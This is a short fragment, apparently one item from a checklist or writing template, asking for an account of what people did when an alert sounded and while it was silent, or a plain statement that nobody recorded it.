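- what people did when the alert sounded and while it was silent, or a plain statement that nobody recorded it
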